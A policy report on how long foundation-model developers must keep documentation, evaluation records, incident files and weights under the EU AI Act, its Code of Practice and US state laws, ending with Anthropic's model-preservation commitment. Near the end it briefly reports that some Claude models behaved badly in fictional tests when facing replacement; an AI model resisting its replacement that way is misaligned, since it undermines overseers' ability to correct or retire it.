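# Record keeping and risk monitoring for foundation models after release

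## What is kept and what is watched after a model is released

A foundation model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. EU law calls them general-purpose AI models. Whether a model meets the definition in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, depends on whether it can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a rough test. A model normally counts if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which is about what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters.

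The developer, the organisation that trains and releases a model, usually keeps adjusting it after release. Customers also find uses that nobody tested, and sometimes something goes wrong. Anyone investigating needs records of how the developer built and tested the model, and some evidence of how people have used it since release. People disagree about how long to keep the records and who should gather the evidence.

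### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has about 405 billion of them. The weights and a fairly small amount of code make up the model, so anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it, copy it or train it further.

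A hosted model's weights stay on servers that belong to the developer or a business partner. Users send text through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which one program calls another) and get an answer back. Whoever runs the servers can record the exchange, block a customer, swap in a different model or shut the service down. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back. Some developers publish a model's weights and also sell hosted access to it.

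### How a model changes after release

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, such as people's preferences between two answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Developers can do more post-training after release, and this is mostly what people mean by retraining a released model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller scale, usually for a narrower purpose, and customers as well as developers can often do it. Like pre-training and post-training, it changes the model's weights.

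Other changes leave the weights as they were but alter parts of the system around a hosted model, such as its system prompt, filters or tools. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send email. A model that gains a browser and a code interpreter can do things it could not do before, even though its weights have not changed.

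The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its glossary treats models "fine-tuned for different purposes", or given different tools or safeguards, as versions of one model. The glossary appears in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the part of the code that covers the most capable models.

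The names developers give these versions can mislead. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. An alias is a stable name that may point to different snapshots over time. A company that builds its product on an alias gets each improvement automatically, but it may not notice when the model's behavior changes. A silent update is a change to a deployed model's behavior that the developer does not publicly disclose.

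*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a standard form for documenting a model, which includes a field for evidence that the model is authentic. For downloadable files, the suggested evidence is a secure hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if even one weight changes. For a hosted service, it is the web address where the service runs. Unlike a hash, the address does not identify a particular set of weights, because the developer may later run different weights there.

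### Five kinds of record

Arguments about "keeping the records" often run together five things that differ a good deal in size, in sensitivity and in who needs them.

Technical documentation describes a model's design, training, testing and safeguards. Oliver and Bommasani's form recommends 20 words on the model's architecture, 400 on the main steps of training and 200 on the reasons for the key design choices. Crosses beside each item show who may see it. Companies that build on the model get the input and output formats and the hardware and software the model needs, which helps them choose a model and meet their own legal duties. They are not told how the developer trained it. If they need more information to understand the model's limits, a developer that has signed the Code normally has 14 days to answer. Regulators can see most of the documentation, but only on request and with a stated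 legal basis and purpose.

Evaluation results overlap with that file because the Act requires the technical documentation to include the outcome of testing. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of exam questions, a simulated hacking task, or an attempt to talk the model past its safeguards. The scores fit in a short file, but checking whether they were right, or whether they still hold, requires the questions, settings, code and transcripts. The developer has the most use for this material because it has to compare each new version with the last. Outside evaluators need it to reproduce a result, and regulators get a sample. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories with the most capable models include in their risk report five randomly selected inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

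An incident file begins when something has gone wrong. Under the definition that the European Commission reproduces, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. The file covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and, eventually, a root cause analysis. Regulators use it to decide whether to step in, and developers use it to decide what to fix. The Code's drafters worried that by the time a developer hears of an incident, the relevant information may already be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" (in the Future of Life Institute's copy), so they wanted developers to start tracking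 it before then.

Logs of user conversations contain what people typed and what the model answered, and may also include the time, the account and the model version. They are the most direct record of actual use. They are bulky, and they are the most sensitive of the five for ordinary people, who type in medical questions, business plans and other people's names. Developers want them for spotting abuse, and incident investigators can hardly work without them, because the root-cause analysis in the Code has to cover the inputs that led to the harmful output. Most users would prefer to have the logs deleted.

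The weights are the model itself, and they are the only one of the five records on which anybody can run a new test. If researchers invent a better test for some dangerous ability in 2028, they will need the weights of a 2026 model to test it. The developer, outside evaluators and regulators might all want the weights for that reason, but the weights could also be stolen, and storing them safely costs money. Under the Code's safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories protect the weights until they either publish or securely delete them. The chapter's list of documentation to retain covers descriptions of the architecture, the evaluations, the safeguards and the products that use the model, but not the weights. A signatory could therefore have all the listed documentation for a model after every copy of its weights has been deleted.

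For each kind of record, a rule has to set how long it must be kept (the retention period) and which event starts that period. Under the Code, the retention period for the technical file is ten years from when the developer places the model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU by any route, whether API, download or cloud service. For incident files, it is at least five years from the incident or the write-up, whichever is later.

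### Who the parties are

Suppose a software firm sells lawyers a research assistant built on a model that another company trained. The company that trained the model is the developer (EU law calls it the provider). The software firm is a downstream developer, an organisation that builds a product on someone else's model or modifies that model. The firm rents access to the model from a cloud platform, which runs it under an agreement with the developer. The platform is a host, an organisation that runs a model for customers without having trained it. The lawyer is the user. If the assistant invents a precedent and a client loses a case because of it, the firm or the host may have the conversation in its logs, the developer has the test results, and the regulator has to request both.

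The AI Office, a European Commission body, supervises developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise many of the products built on these models and request any information they need about the underlying model through the AI Office.

EU law treats these parties unevenly. The Act's definitions, as the European Commission reproduces them, cover the provider and the downstream provider but not a host as such. A downstream developer that fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and even then the developer has to document only the modification. Very few firms will come near that threshold, so most fine-tuned versions have no documentation of their own under these rules.

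### What monitoring means

Post-market monitoring means gathering information on a model's abilities, behaviour, use and effects after the developer has placed it on the market. The term comes from product regulation. The Act defines a post-market monitoring system only for AI systems, the finished products that people use, but the Code extends the idea to the most capable models. According to the glossary that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, monitoring lasts from when a model is placed on the market until its retirement, when the developer stops making it available. Methods include collecting user feedback and searching public forums.

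Before release, a signatory judges that its model's risks are acceptable and records why. Monitoring after release should show whether that judgment still holds and whether the risk report needs an update. Pre-release tests cover only what the testers thought of in the time they had, and a large number of users will try things the testers didn't consider.

### Which duties fall on which models

The EU sets two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, all of them must keep technical documentation up to date, inform downstream developers, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if they also publish the weights and basic information about the model. The second tier covers models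 with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* text, developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. An open licence does not exempt them. The AI Office has been able to enforce both tiers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

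### Two difficulties

All of these rules assume that the file describes the model in use, but a foundation model can change after its file is written. The developer may retrain it, give it new tools, or point its alias at another snapshot. Signatories of the Code commit to updating the file and keeping earlier versions, but someone first has to decide that a change is big enough to matter. A downstream developer that tested its product in March may be relying on a changed model by June, while its own documentation still describes the March version.

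Retiring a model ends users' access to it only if the developer is the sole host. When a developer retires an open-weight model, it takes down its own download link, but other people keep their copies, hosts can go on selling access, and anyone with modest skill can try to fine-tune the safeguards away. Under the Code, monitoring stops at retirement and the commitment to secure the weights stops at publication, even though neither event affects copies already running on other people's servers.

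## Keeping a fixed file for ten years

The usual European approach is to keep the technical file for ten years from the day the developer first supplies the model in the EU. Much of its appeal is practical. The period is the same for companies of every size, and nobody has to estimate how dangerous a model is before deciding what to keep. The period starts with an event that happens once, usually in public, and is recorded in announcements and invoices. The developer therefore knows on launch day when it may delete the file, and a regulator who asks for the file in year six does not have to argue about whether it should still exist. If the period ran from the end of the model's use, somebody would have to establish when that use ended, which is hard if several hosts offer the model.

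### From product safety to foundation models

EU product-safety law has worked this way for decades. The manufacturer of a toy or a power saw writes technical documentation showing how the design meets the safety requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, and keeps both for inspectors. Decision 768/2008, the EU's template for product laws, leaves legislators to set the retention period in proportion to the product's life cycle and risk. They have mostly chosen ten years, though makers of implanted medical devices must keep their files for at least fifteen.

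Under the Machinery Directive of 2006, the ten years start when the last unit in a production run is made, so a company that makes the same saw for twelve years keeps its file for about twenty-two. A foundation model has no production run. The ten years start when the developer places it on the market, even though the developer goes on supplying it afterwards, perhaps for years.

The AI Act extended the ten-year period to high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* lists what their providers must keep: the technical documentation, the quality management paperwork, the EU declaration of conformity, and any decisions and approved changes from notified bodies (the outside organisations that certify some products). The ten years start when the provider places the system on the market or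 puts it into service. The article takes effect on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Commission's 2021 proposal applied the ten-year rule to high-risk systems and had nothing specific on foundation models. Parliament added Article 28b on foundation models to its own version, which it voted on in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. The article's third paragraph would have required developers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market or putting it into service, as for high-risk systems. That text was Parliament's position for negotiations with the member states and never became law. The final Act kept a documentation duty for developers but put the ten-year requirement in a different provision.

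### A period for the representative and none for the developer

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date, but it sets no retention period in the European Commission's consolidated text, current to 27 July 2026. It also has no rule about old versions, so a developer could arguably comply by overwriting the file each time the model changes.

The ten-year period is set in Article 54, which applies only to developers established outside the EU. Before placing a model on the market, they must appoint an authorised representative inside the EU. Friedl (2025), on the website of the law firm Taylor Wessing, finds the same kind of requirement in the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Medical Devices Regulation, among others, and explains that the representative gives people in Europe an accessible point of contact. Under Article 54, in the Future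 of Life Institute's copy, the representative checks that the documentation exists and that the developer has met its other duties. It then keeps a copy of the documentation and the developer's contact details available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the developer places the model on the market.

If an American company releases a model in 2026, its representative in Dublin must hold a copy of the file until 2036. Oddly, a French company that releases a similar model on the same day needs no representative, and neither article sets a minimum period for which it must keep its file. The best defence of the text is that Article 53 requires the file "for the purpose of providing it, upon request", so the developer must have one whenever a valid request arrives. That implies keeping a current file for as long as the duty lasts, but it is a much weaker basis for requiring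 the developer to keep a version it replaced two years ago.

The representative's copy is also less secure than it looks. A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must end the mandate and immediately inform the AI Office, but Article 54 has no rule on where the copy goes next. Neither article covers bankruptcy, whereas Article 18 requires each member state to arrange for the documents on a high-risk system to remain available if the provider or its representative goes bankrupt or shuts down. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, Bryson (2025) raised company closures and asked whether to "ensure a demand is generated on the occasion of any bankruptcy". The Code's final measures on documentation contain no such trigger. The lack of a bankruptcy rule seems more serious than the missing period for French developers, because ten years is a long time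 in the life of an AI company and most French developers will keep their files anyway.

### What signatories of the Code promise

The Code of Practice supplies most of the periods that Article 53 lacks, for developers that sign it.

| Record | Which models | Minimum period | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the model documentation (Measure 1.1) | All, except exempt open-source models | Ten years | Placing the model on the market |
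| Architecture, integration into AI systems, evaluations and safeguards (Measure 10.1) | Models with systemic risk | Ten years | Placing the model on the market |
| Serious-incident files (Measure 9.4) | Models with systemic risk | Five years | The date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later |

Under Measure 1.1 of the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a signatory completes its documentation before placing the model on the market. When relevant information changes, including when the signatory releases an updated version of the same model, it updates the documentation and keeps the previous versions until the ten years are up instead of overwriting them. Someone investigating a harm that occurred in March can then read the documentation as it stood that month.

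An old file is useful as evidence only if its reader can trust that nobody has since altered it to look better. Under Measure 1.3, signatories control the documentation for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance, and protect it from "unintended alterations". The measure encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but doesn't name any. It also doesn't require a timestamp, a hash lodged with an outsider, or anything else that would let a regulator detect an intentional rewrite, although any of these would take little effort.

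Measure 10.1 calls for detailed descriptions of the more sensitive material in the table. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the retention period is "at least 10 years". Unlike Measure 1.1, it does not explicitly require signatories to keep superseded versions, although keeping "documentation" for ten years would achieve little if they could replace its contents every month.

The same measure has a second list, which covers the processes and key decisions in the developer's risk assessment and its justifications for relying on one safety practice over another. Signatories "keep track of" this information but need not collect it in one place until the AI Office asks for it. The sentence setting the ten-year period comes before this list and appears not to apply to it. That is unfortunate for later investigators, because minutes of the meeting at which managers accepted a risk may reveal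 more than the test scores the managers saw.

Incident files have their own retention period, which can end later than the other two. If a serious incident happens nine years after a model's release, the signatory keeps the incident file until at least year fourteen. By then, the signatory may have deleted the technical documentation that would help a reader understand what went wrong.

### What the Model Documentation Form contains

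Signatories can meet Measure 1.1 by filling in the Model Documentation Form. The version in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, starts with the model's exact name, its family, the models it builds on, and the dates of its first release anywhere and its release in the EU. The form then covers the model's size and architecture, the kinds of input and output it handles, where people can get it and under what licence, and which uses the developer intends or forbids.

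The longest parts concern training, where the developer describes the main stages and explains its design choices. It gives the type, source and amount of data, how it obtained and cleaned them, and what it did about illegal content, personal data and bias. It also reports the computing power and energy training used. The draft form had a further page for models with systemic risk, on evaluations, adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave), later adaptations and system architecture. In the final Code, Measure 10.1 covers the extra documentation for these models.

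The ten-year retention period starts on the date of EU release, which the form records. Each copy of the form also has a version number and the date of its last update, so readers can tell which version they have. In the field for parent models, a developer that builds on somebody else's model may attach a copy of that model's documentation, link to it, or note that it is inaccessible. Attaching a copy is safer than linking, because the link may stop working while the newer model's file must still be kept. For example, if the parent model reaches the market in 2026 and the newer model in 2030, the parent's retention period ends in 2036, but the newer model's file has to last until 2040.

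The form is also short. The recommended lengths in the third draft add up to about 2,900 words, excluding the numerical fields and the page for systemic risk. Even if a developer updated the form every month for ten years, the 120 versions would take up less space than a few photographs, so storage is not a reasonable objection to keeping them. Evaluation transcripts take up more space, but a signatory could discard them and still comply with Measure 10.1, which calls for a description of the evaluations and their results.

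### How the periods changed between drafts

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, would have required signatories to keep model documentation "as evidence of compliance", without stating for how long, and incident documentation for at least 12 months. The third draft introduced the form, which the Commission presented as a way to record the necessary information in a single place. It would also have required signatories to keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's withdrawal from the market, which is longer than the period in force today.

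The final Code starts the ten-year period earlier, when the model is placed on the market. For a model on sale from 2026 to 2032, the period now ends in 2036 instead of 2042. By contrast, the retention period for incident files grew from one year in the second draft to five in the final text.

The final measure includes no explanation for the earlier start. The most likely reason is that it matches Article 54, so that a foreign developer and its representative can delete their copies on the same day. The drafters of a voluntary code may also have been reluctant to ask signatories for more than the Act requires of anyone. Withdrawal is also harder to define than release, because other people may keep running a model after its developer retires it. Still, the third draft was closer to the machinery rule, under which the file must be kept for ten years after the last sale.

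### Late questions from regulators

The main argument for keeping records for a long period is that people ask for them late. A regulator may need years to notice a problem and more to investigate it. The time limits on fines in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) give some idea of how late it could act. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

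The Commission can fine a developer within five years of the misconduct. If the misconduct continues or recurs, the five years begin on the day it stops. Any step in an investigation, such as a request for documents or for access to the model, restarts the five years. Even with restarts, the power to fine ends after ten years, not counting any time the matter is before the EU's Court of Justice.

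Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 September 2026 with an incomplete file and completes it the next week. Without an investigation, the Commission has until September 2031 to impose a fine. If it requests documents in 2030, it has until 2035, and another request in 2034 extends the deadline to the ten-year limit in September 2036. The developer must keep the file until the same month, so for a brief mistake at release, the retention period closely matches the longest period the Commission could have to impose a fine.

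The problem is much worse for a mistake that lasts. If the developer stops updating its documentation in 2028 and never resumes before retiring the model in 2034, the five-year limit on fines starts in 2034. The Commission could fine it until at least 2039, and until 2044 if it keeps investigating, but Measure 1.1 would let the developer delete all its superseded files in 2036. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it based its decision on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. In either situation, it would want to compare the old file with the new one.

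Recital 10 of the safety chapter is based on a different concern, that evidence may be lost before a developer hears of an incident. This is a good reason to start recording early, but not by itself a reason to keep records for ten years, because a developer that recorded everything and deleted it after two years would have done what the recital recommends. The case for ten years depends on how late people discover harm. The recital also provides that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make staff and their lawyers a little less nervous about writing things down.

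### Late claims for compensation

Injured people can take longer to act than regulators. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product that harmed them went on the market, whatever they knew. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years. If somebody substantially modifies the product, a new ten-year period starts for the modified version.

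The ordinary time limit for claims is also ten years, so keeping the file for ten years leaves no margin even in the simplest case. A claimant can sue in the last week of year ten, and the developer might delete the file before it receives the court papers. When a product is newer than the model inside it, the developer may delete the file while claims are still possible. If a software firm launches a legal assistant in 2030 on a model from 2026, its clients can bring claims until 2040, but the model's developer may delete its documentation in 2036. An injury that develops slowly could lead to a claim in 2051 over a 2026 product.

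Substantial modification creates another mismatch. Under the directive, it restarts the ten-year period for claims, while under Measure 1.1 the retention period for an updated version of the same model still runs from the original date. A developer that substantially modifies a model in year eight could therefore face claims over that change for ten more years, but have to keep the superseded documentation for only two of them.

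Developers do have their own reason to keep files for longer. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. A developer with a good testing record will want to be able to produce it. But the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, which excludes a file deleted on schedule. A developer with a file that would help the claimant might therefore want to delete it on the first permitted day. The claimant might still benefit from the directive's other presumptions, including one for technically complex cases.

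### A file replaced in year nine

The biggest weakness of the fixed period is that it gives the most recently replaced versions the least protection. If a developer replaces a version of its documentation *t* years after placing the model on the market, Measure 1.1 requires it to keep the old version for another 10 − *t* years. The developer must keep a version replaced after nine years for only one more, and after the tenth year it can discard each old version as soon as it has written the next. An investigator would prefer later versions to be kept longer, since a harm discovered in year eleven is more likely to involve the model as it was in year nine than as it was at launch.

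Supporters of the rule can reply that the year-nine problem is real but will seldom arise, because few models will last that long. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times. When a developer trains a successor from scratch and places it on the market, that model gets its own file and ten-year period. The rule also lets the developer discard only superseded versions of the file, because the developer must keep an up-to-date one for as long as it has duties under Article 53.

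That is a fair reply for the flagship models that large companies compete to replace. It works less well for a model inside a hospital device or a factory control system, where the customer may want the same model for fifteen years with occasional repairs. It also depends on developers treating a big change as a new model, and the Code lets them avoid this because its glossary allows one model to have many versions. A company could retrain a model every year under the same name and keep 2026 as the starting date.

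Counting the ten years from each version's release would keep the advantages of a fixed date. Developers would then keep the file for a version replaced in year nine until ten years after that version's release, however old the model was. They would have to track several expiry dates instead of one, but the form already has a version number and a date, and the files are tiny. This would not settle what should happen when people use a version for more than ten years, which is the main argument for tying the period to deployment instead.

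### The exemption for open-source models

Many developers do not have to keep a file, because Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from its documentation duties. To qualify, a model's licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights with information on the architecture and how to use the model. A licence that allowed only academic research would probably not qualify. Article 54 also exempts these developers from appointing a representative, and the Code's documentation measures do not apply to them. None of these exemptions covers models with systemic risk, whatever their licence.

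There is a decent argument for treating open-source models differently, because their weights tend to survive on other people's computers. A researcher in 2036 will probably be able to download a popular model from 2026 and test it directly, which for many questions is better than reading ten-year-old documentation.

However, the weights do not show which harmful material the developer filtered out of the training data, which tests it ran before release, or which warnings it ignored. The exemption requires developers to publish information about the model's architecture and use, but not about its training or testing. It also does not require them to keep their web pages online for ten years. Parliament's Article 28b would have applied to foundation models whatever their licence, so open-source developers would have had to keep a file too.

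The missing file may create a legal risk for downstream developers. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that gives away a model faces little risk of liability under it. A company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product. In 2036 it might have to defend the product in court without any record of how the university tested the model, because the university never had to write one. When choosing the model, a careful company would save whatever the university had published about it.

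## Keeping records for as long as the model is in use

A model can do harm for as long as people use it, so it makes sense to tie the retention period to the length of use. The usual rule in American state bills is that the developer keeps records while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. Investigators then have five years to request the records even if a harm occurs on the last day of deployment.

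If a model stays in use for *L* years, a file kept for a fixed ten years expires in year 10, and a file kept until five years after use ends expires in year *L* + 5. When a harm occurs in year *u*, investigators have 10 − *u* years to consult the fixed-term file, which leaves them no time if the harm occurs in year 10 or later. Under the other rule they have *L* + 5 − *u* years, which is always at least five because *u* cannot be larger than *L*.

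The two rules give the same date when *L* is five, and for shorter lives the fixed file lasts longer. Many hosted models have short lives. Most of the retired models in *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of retirements, lasted between one and two years. Claude Opus 4.1, a snapshot dated 5 August 2025, retired on 5 August 2026. Under deployment plus five years, the company could delete its records in August 2031 if no other platform kept offering the model, four years before a ten-year file would expire. The rule therefore extends record keeping for a model inside a factory controller but shortens it for an ordinary chatbot. Keeping the file until the later of the two dates would solve this, but none of the state laws below requires it.

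### Retention clauses in US state laws

Tying how long records are kept to how long a model is in use goes back at least to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a developer would have had to keep its full safety protocol for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years.

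New York's legislature went further in 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text. The act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train the largest models, and it required them to keep two records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. One was the unredacted safety and security protocol, with the date of every revision. The other was information on the specific tests in any required assessment and their results, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", which a table of scores would not provide.

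Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act but persuaded legislators to accept a near-complete rewrite. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed wording almost identical to California's SB 53, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. They did not restore the long retention period. The replacement bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and put a new one in its place. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

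The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its only retention rule, in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), concerns redactions. A developer may black out parts of the documents it has to publish, for example to protect trade secrets or national security, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. The article doesn't specify when the five years start. The natural starting point is when the developer publishes the redacted document, because the duty arises then. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same clause and also leaves out the starting point, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

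These clauses cover far less than New York's 2025 text did. Developers publish a general safety framework and a report on each model, and the report only has to summarize the risk assessments. A developer that publishes a two-page summary with nothing blacked out has nothing to keep under them. The new office that will enforce New York's law can make rules to implement it, and might use that power to set a starting date. It is less clear that the office could bring back the duty to keep test records, since its express power to add requirements covers reporting and publication.

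Illinois applies the deployment formula to only one document, the audit report. Under SB 315, in force from 1 January 2027, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them to keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The report covers the developer's compliance and internal controls, the auditor's methods, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. It need not include the test results themselves, and the developer may forbid the auditor to copy or keep any materials, so the report could easily be kept longer than everything the auditor reviewed. Illinois also has the five-year clause on redactions, again without specifying when the five years begin.

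The words "a frontier model" are a little odd, because the audit covers a company rather than a single model. If they mean any of the developer's frontier models, the developer must keep every audit report until five years after it stops offering such models altogether. That rule would be simple to follow and better for investigators, but a court could also read the clause as covering only the models on sale at the time of the audit. New York's 2025 text used the same words for the safety protocol, but for test records it used "the frontier model", which clearly ties them to the model under test.

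Under New York's 2025 text, the attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of the section that contained the retention duties, and up to $30 million for later ones. The limits in the current New York and Illinois laws are $1 million and $3 million. Both laws list the failures that can lead to a penalty, such as failing to publish a document or report an incident, but neither list includes destroying a record too early.

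### Medicines and aircraft

An older EU rule for medicines also ties records to the life of the product. Under Implementing Regulation 520/2012, a company with a marketing authorisation (permission to sell a medicine) must keep the safety data on that medicine for as long as the authorisation exists and for at least ten years after it ends. Some side effects take ten years or more to appear. In 1971, for example, American doctors linked a rare cancer in young women to diethylstilbestrol, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy.

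Part 21, the EU's rules on aircraft certification, sets no fixed period for keeping design records. The company that holds the approval for a design (the type certificate) must retain the drawings, design data and test reports needed to keep the aircraft safe to fly. A fixed period would make little sense because a design can stay in use for decades. The Douglas DC-3 first flew in 1935, and operators were still flying some commercially in the 2020s.

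The most important similarity between AI models and the other two products is that the maker has information nobody else can reconstruct, and people may need it long after the product first went on sale. An engineer who finds a crack in a forty-year-old wing wants the original load calculations. Similarly, someone who finds a dangerous flaw in an old model will want to know whether the developer saw it in testing.

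Keeping records for as long as a model is in use requires knowing when use ends, which is hard to establish once people have downloaded copies. A developer can list its own customers and licensed hosts, but nobody has a register of downloaded copies, and the copies don't wear out. Medicines and aircraft are easier to track. A medicine's authorisation ends on a recorded date, and the remaining packs soon expire. Aircraft have serial numbers and an entry in a national register, so the authorities know roughly how many of a type are still flying.

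Regulators also control changes to medicines and aircraft much more tightly than changes to models. An aircraft maker needs approval to change a design, and a big enough change needs a new type certificate, so the maker does not decide alone whether it is still the same product. If the certificate holder no longer exists, the aircraft lose their normal permission to fly, and owners have to seek a restricted one. Nothing comparable happens to a model when its developer closes. Copying only the retention rule from aviation is therefore risky, because the rule works as part of a system that tracks each aircraft and can ground it.

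### When deployment ends

Without a register, a rule based on deployment depends on how the law defines "deploy". Under California's law, New York's new article and the Illinois act, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. New York's 2025 text also counted the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing. Under that text, a developer whose staff still used an old model to write code for its products would have had to keep the model's records.

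None of the definitions specifies whose offer counts. On a narrow reading, only the developer's own offer counts, so deployment ends when the developer withdraws the model. On a broad reading, deployment continues as long as anybody offers the model. The broad reading seems right for a licensed host, since a developer that lets a cloud platform keep selling a model is still making it available. It works badly for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that others have already made. The five years might never begin, and the developer would have no way to know whether they had.

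Even when a model is hosted and has only one developer, it can be hard to say when its use ends. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with no change to the API for the time being. Business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, set 31 March for some of its deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn. Anthropic warns its customers that Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host.

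A developer may keep offering a model after its official retirement. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (February 2026), Anthropic gives 5 January as the retirement date but keeps the model available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. Claude Opus 3 is therefore still deployed under any of the statutory definitions.

Legislators could avoid most of this by starting the period when the developer and every host under agreement with it have stopped offering the model, and by making the developer publish that date. For open-weight models they would need a different rule, such as a fixed period starting at the last official release.

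### Keeping the weights too

Investigators who want to check an old model for a newly discovered flaw need its weights, because they can't run a new test on written records. New York's 2025 clause would have required developers to keep enough detail about a test for outsiders to repeat it, but not to keep the model itself.

Some people also want developers to preserve the model's weights. Storage is cheap. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The developer would have to save each snapshot separately, because a later one may behave differently. It should also save the system prompt, the filters, the tool settings and the software that runs the model. Without them, investigators could test the model but not the service that people used.

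The clearest commitment of this kind is Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025). The company promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised a report on each model at retirement, which includes an interview with the model about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, though the company did not promise to act on them.

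Anthropic gave four reasons for the promise, all of them drawbacks of retiring models. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Some users are attached to particular models. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. Lastly, and in the company's words "most speculatively", models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The list did not include accident investigations or requests from regulators, though the research reason comes close. The promise would still be useful to investigators if the company gave them access to the models, but it did not commit to doing so.

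Anthropic presented the promise as a small, low-cost first step. It still retires models because keeping them available to the public is much more expensive, since the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models on offer.

The promise has held so far. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic repeated it in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic's deprecation page still included the promise in December 2026. The main change is that Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available, though it did not promise to do the same for other models. Since then it has retired several more, including Claude Opus 4 in June and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November, and requests to them through its API now fail.

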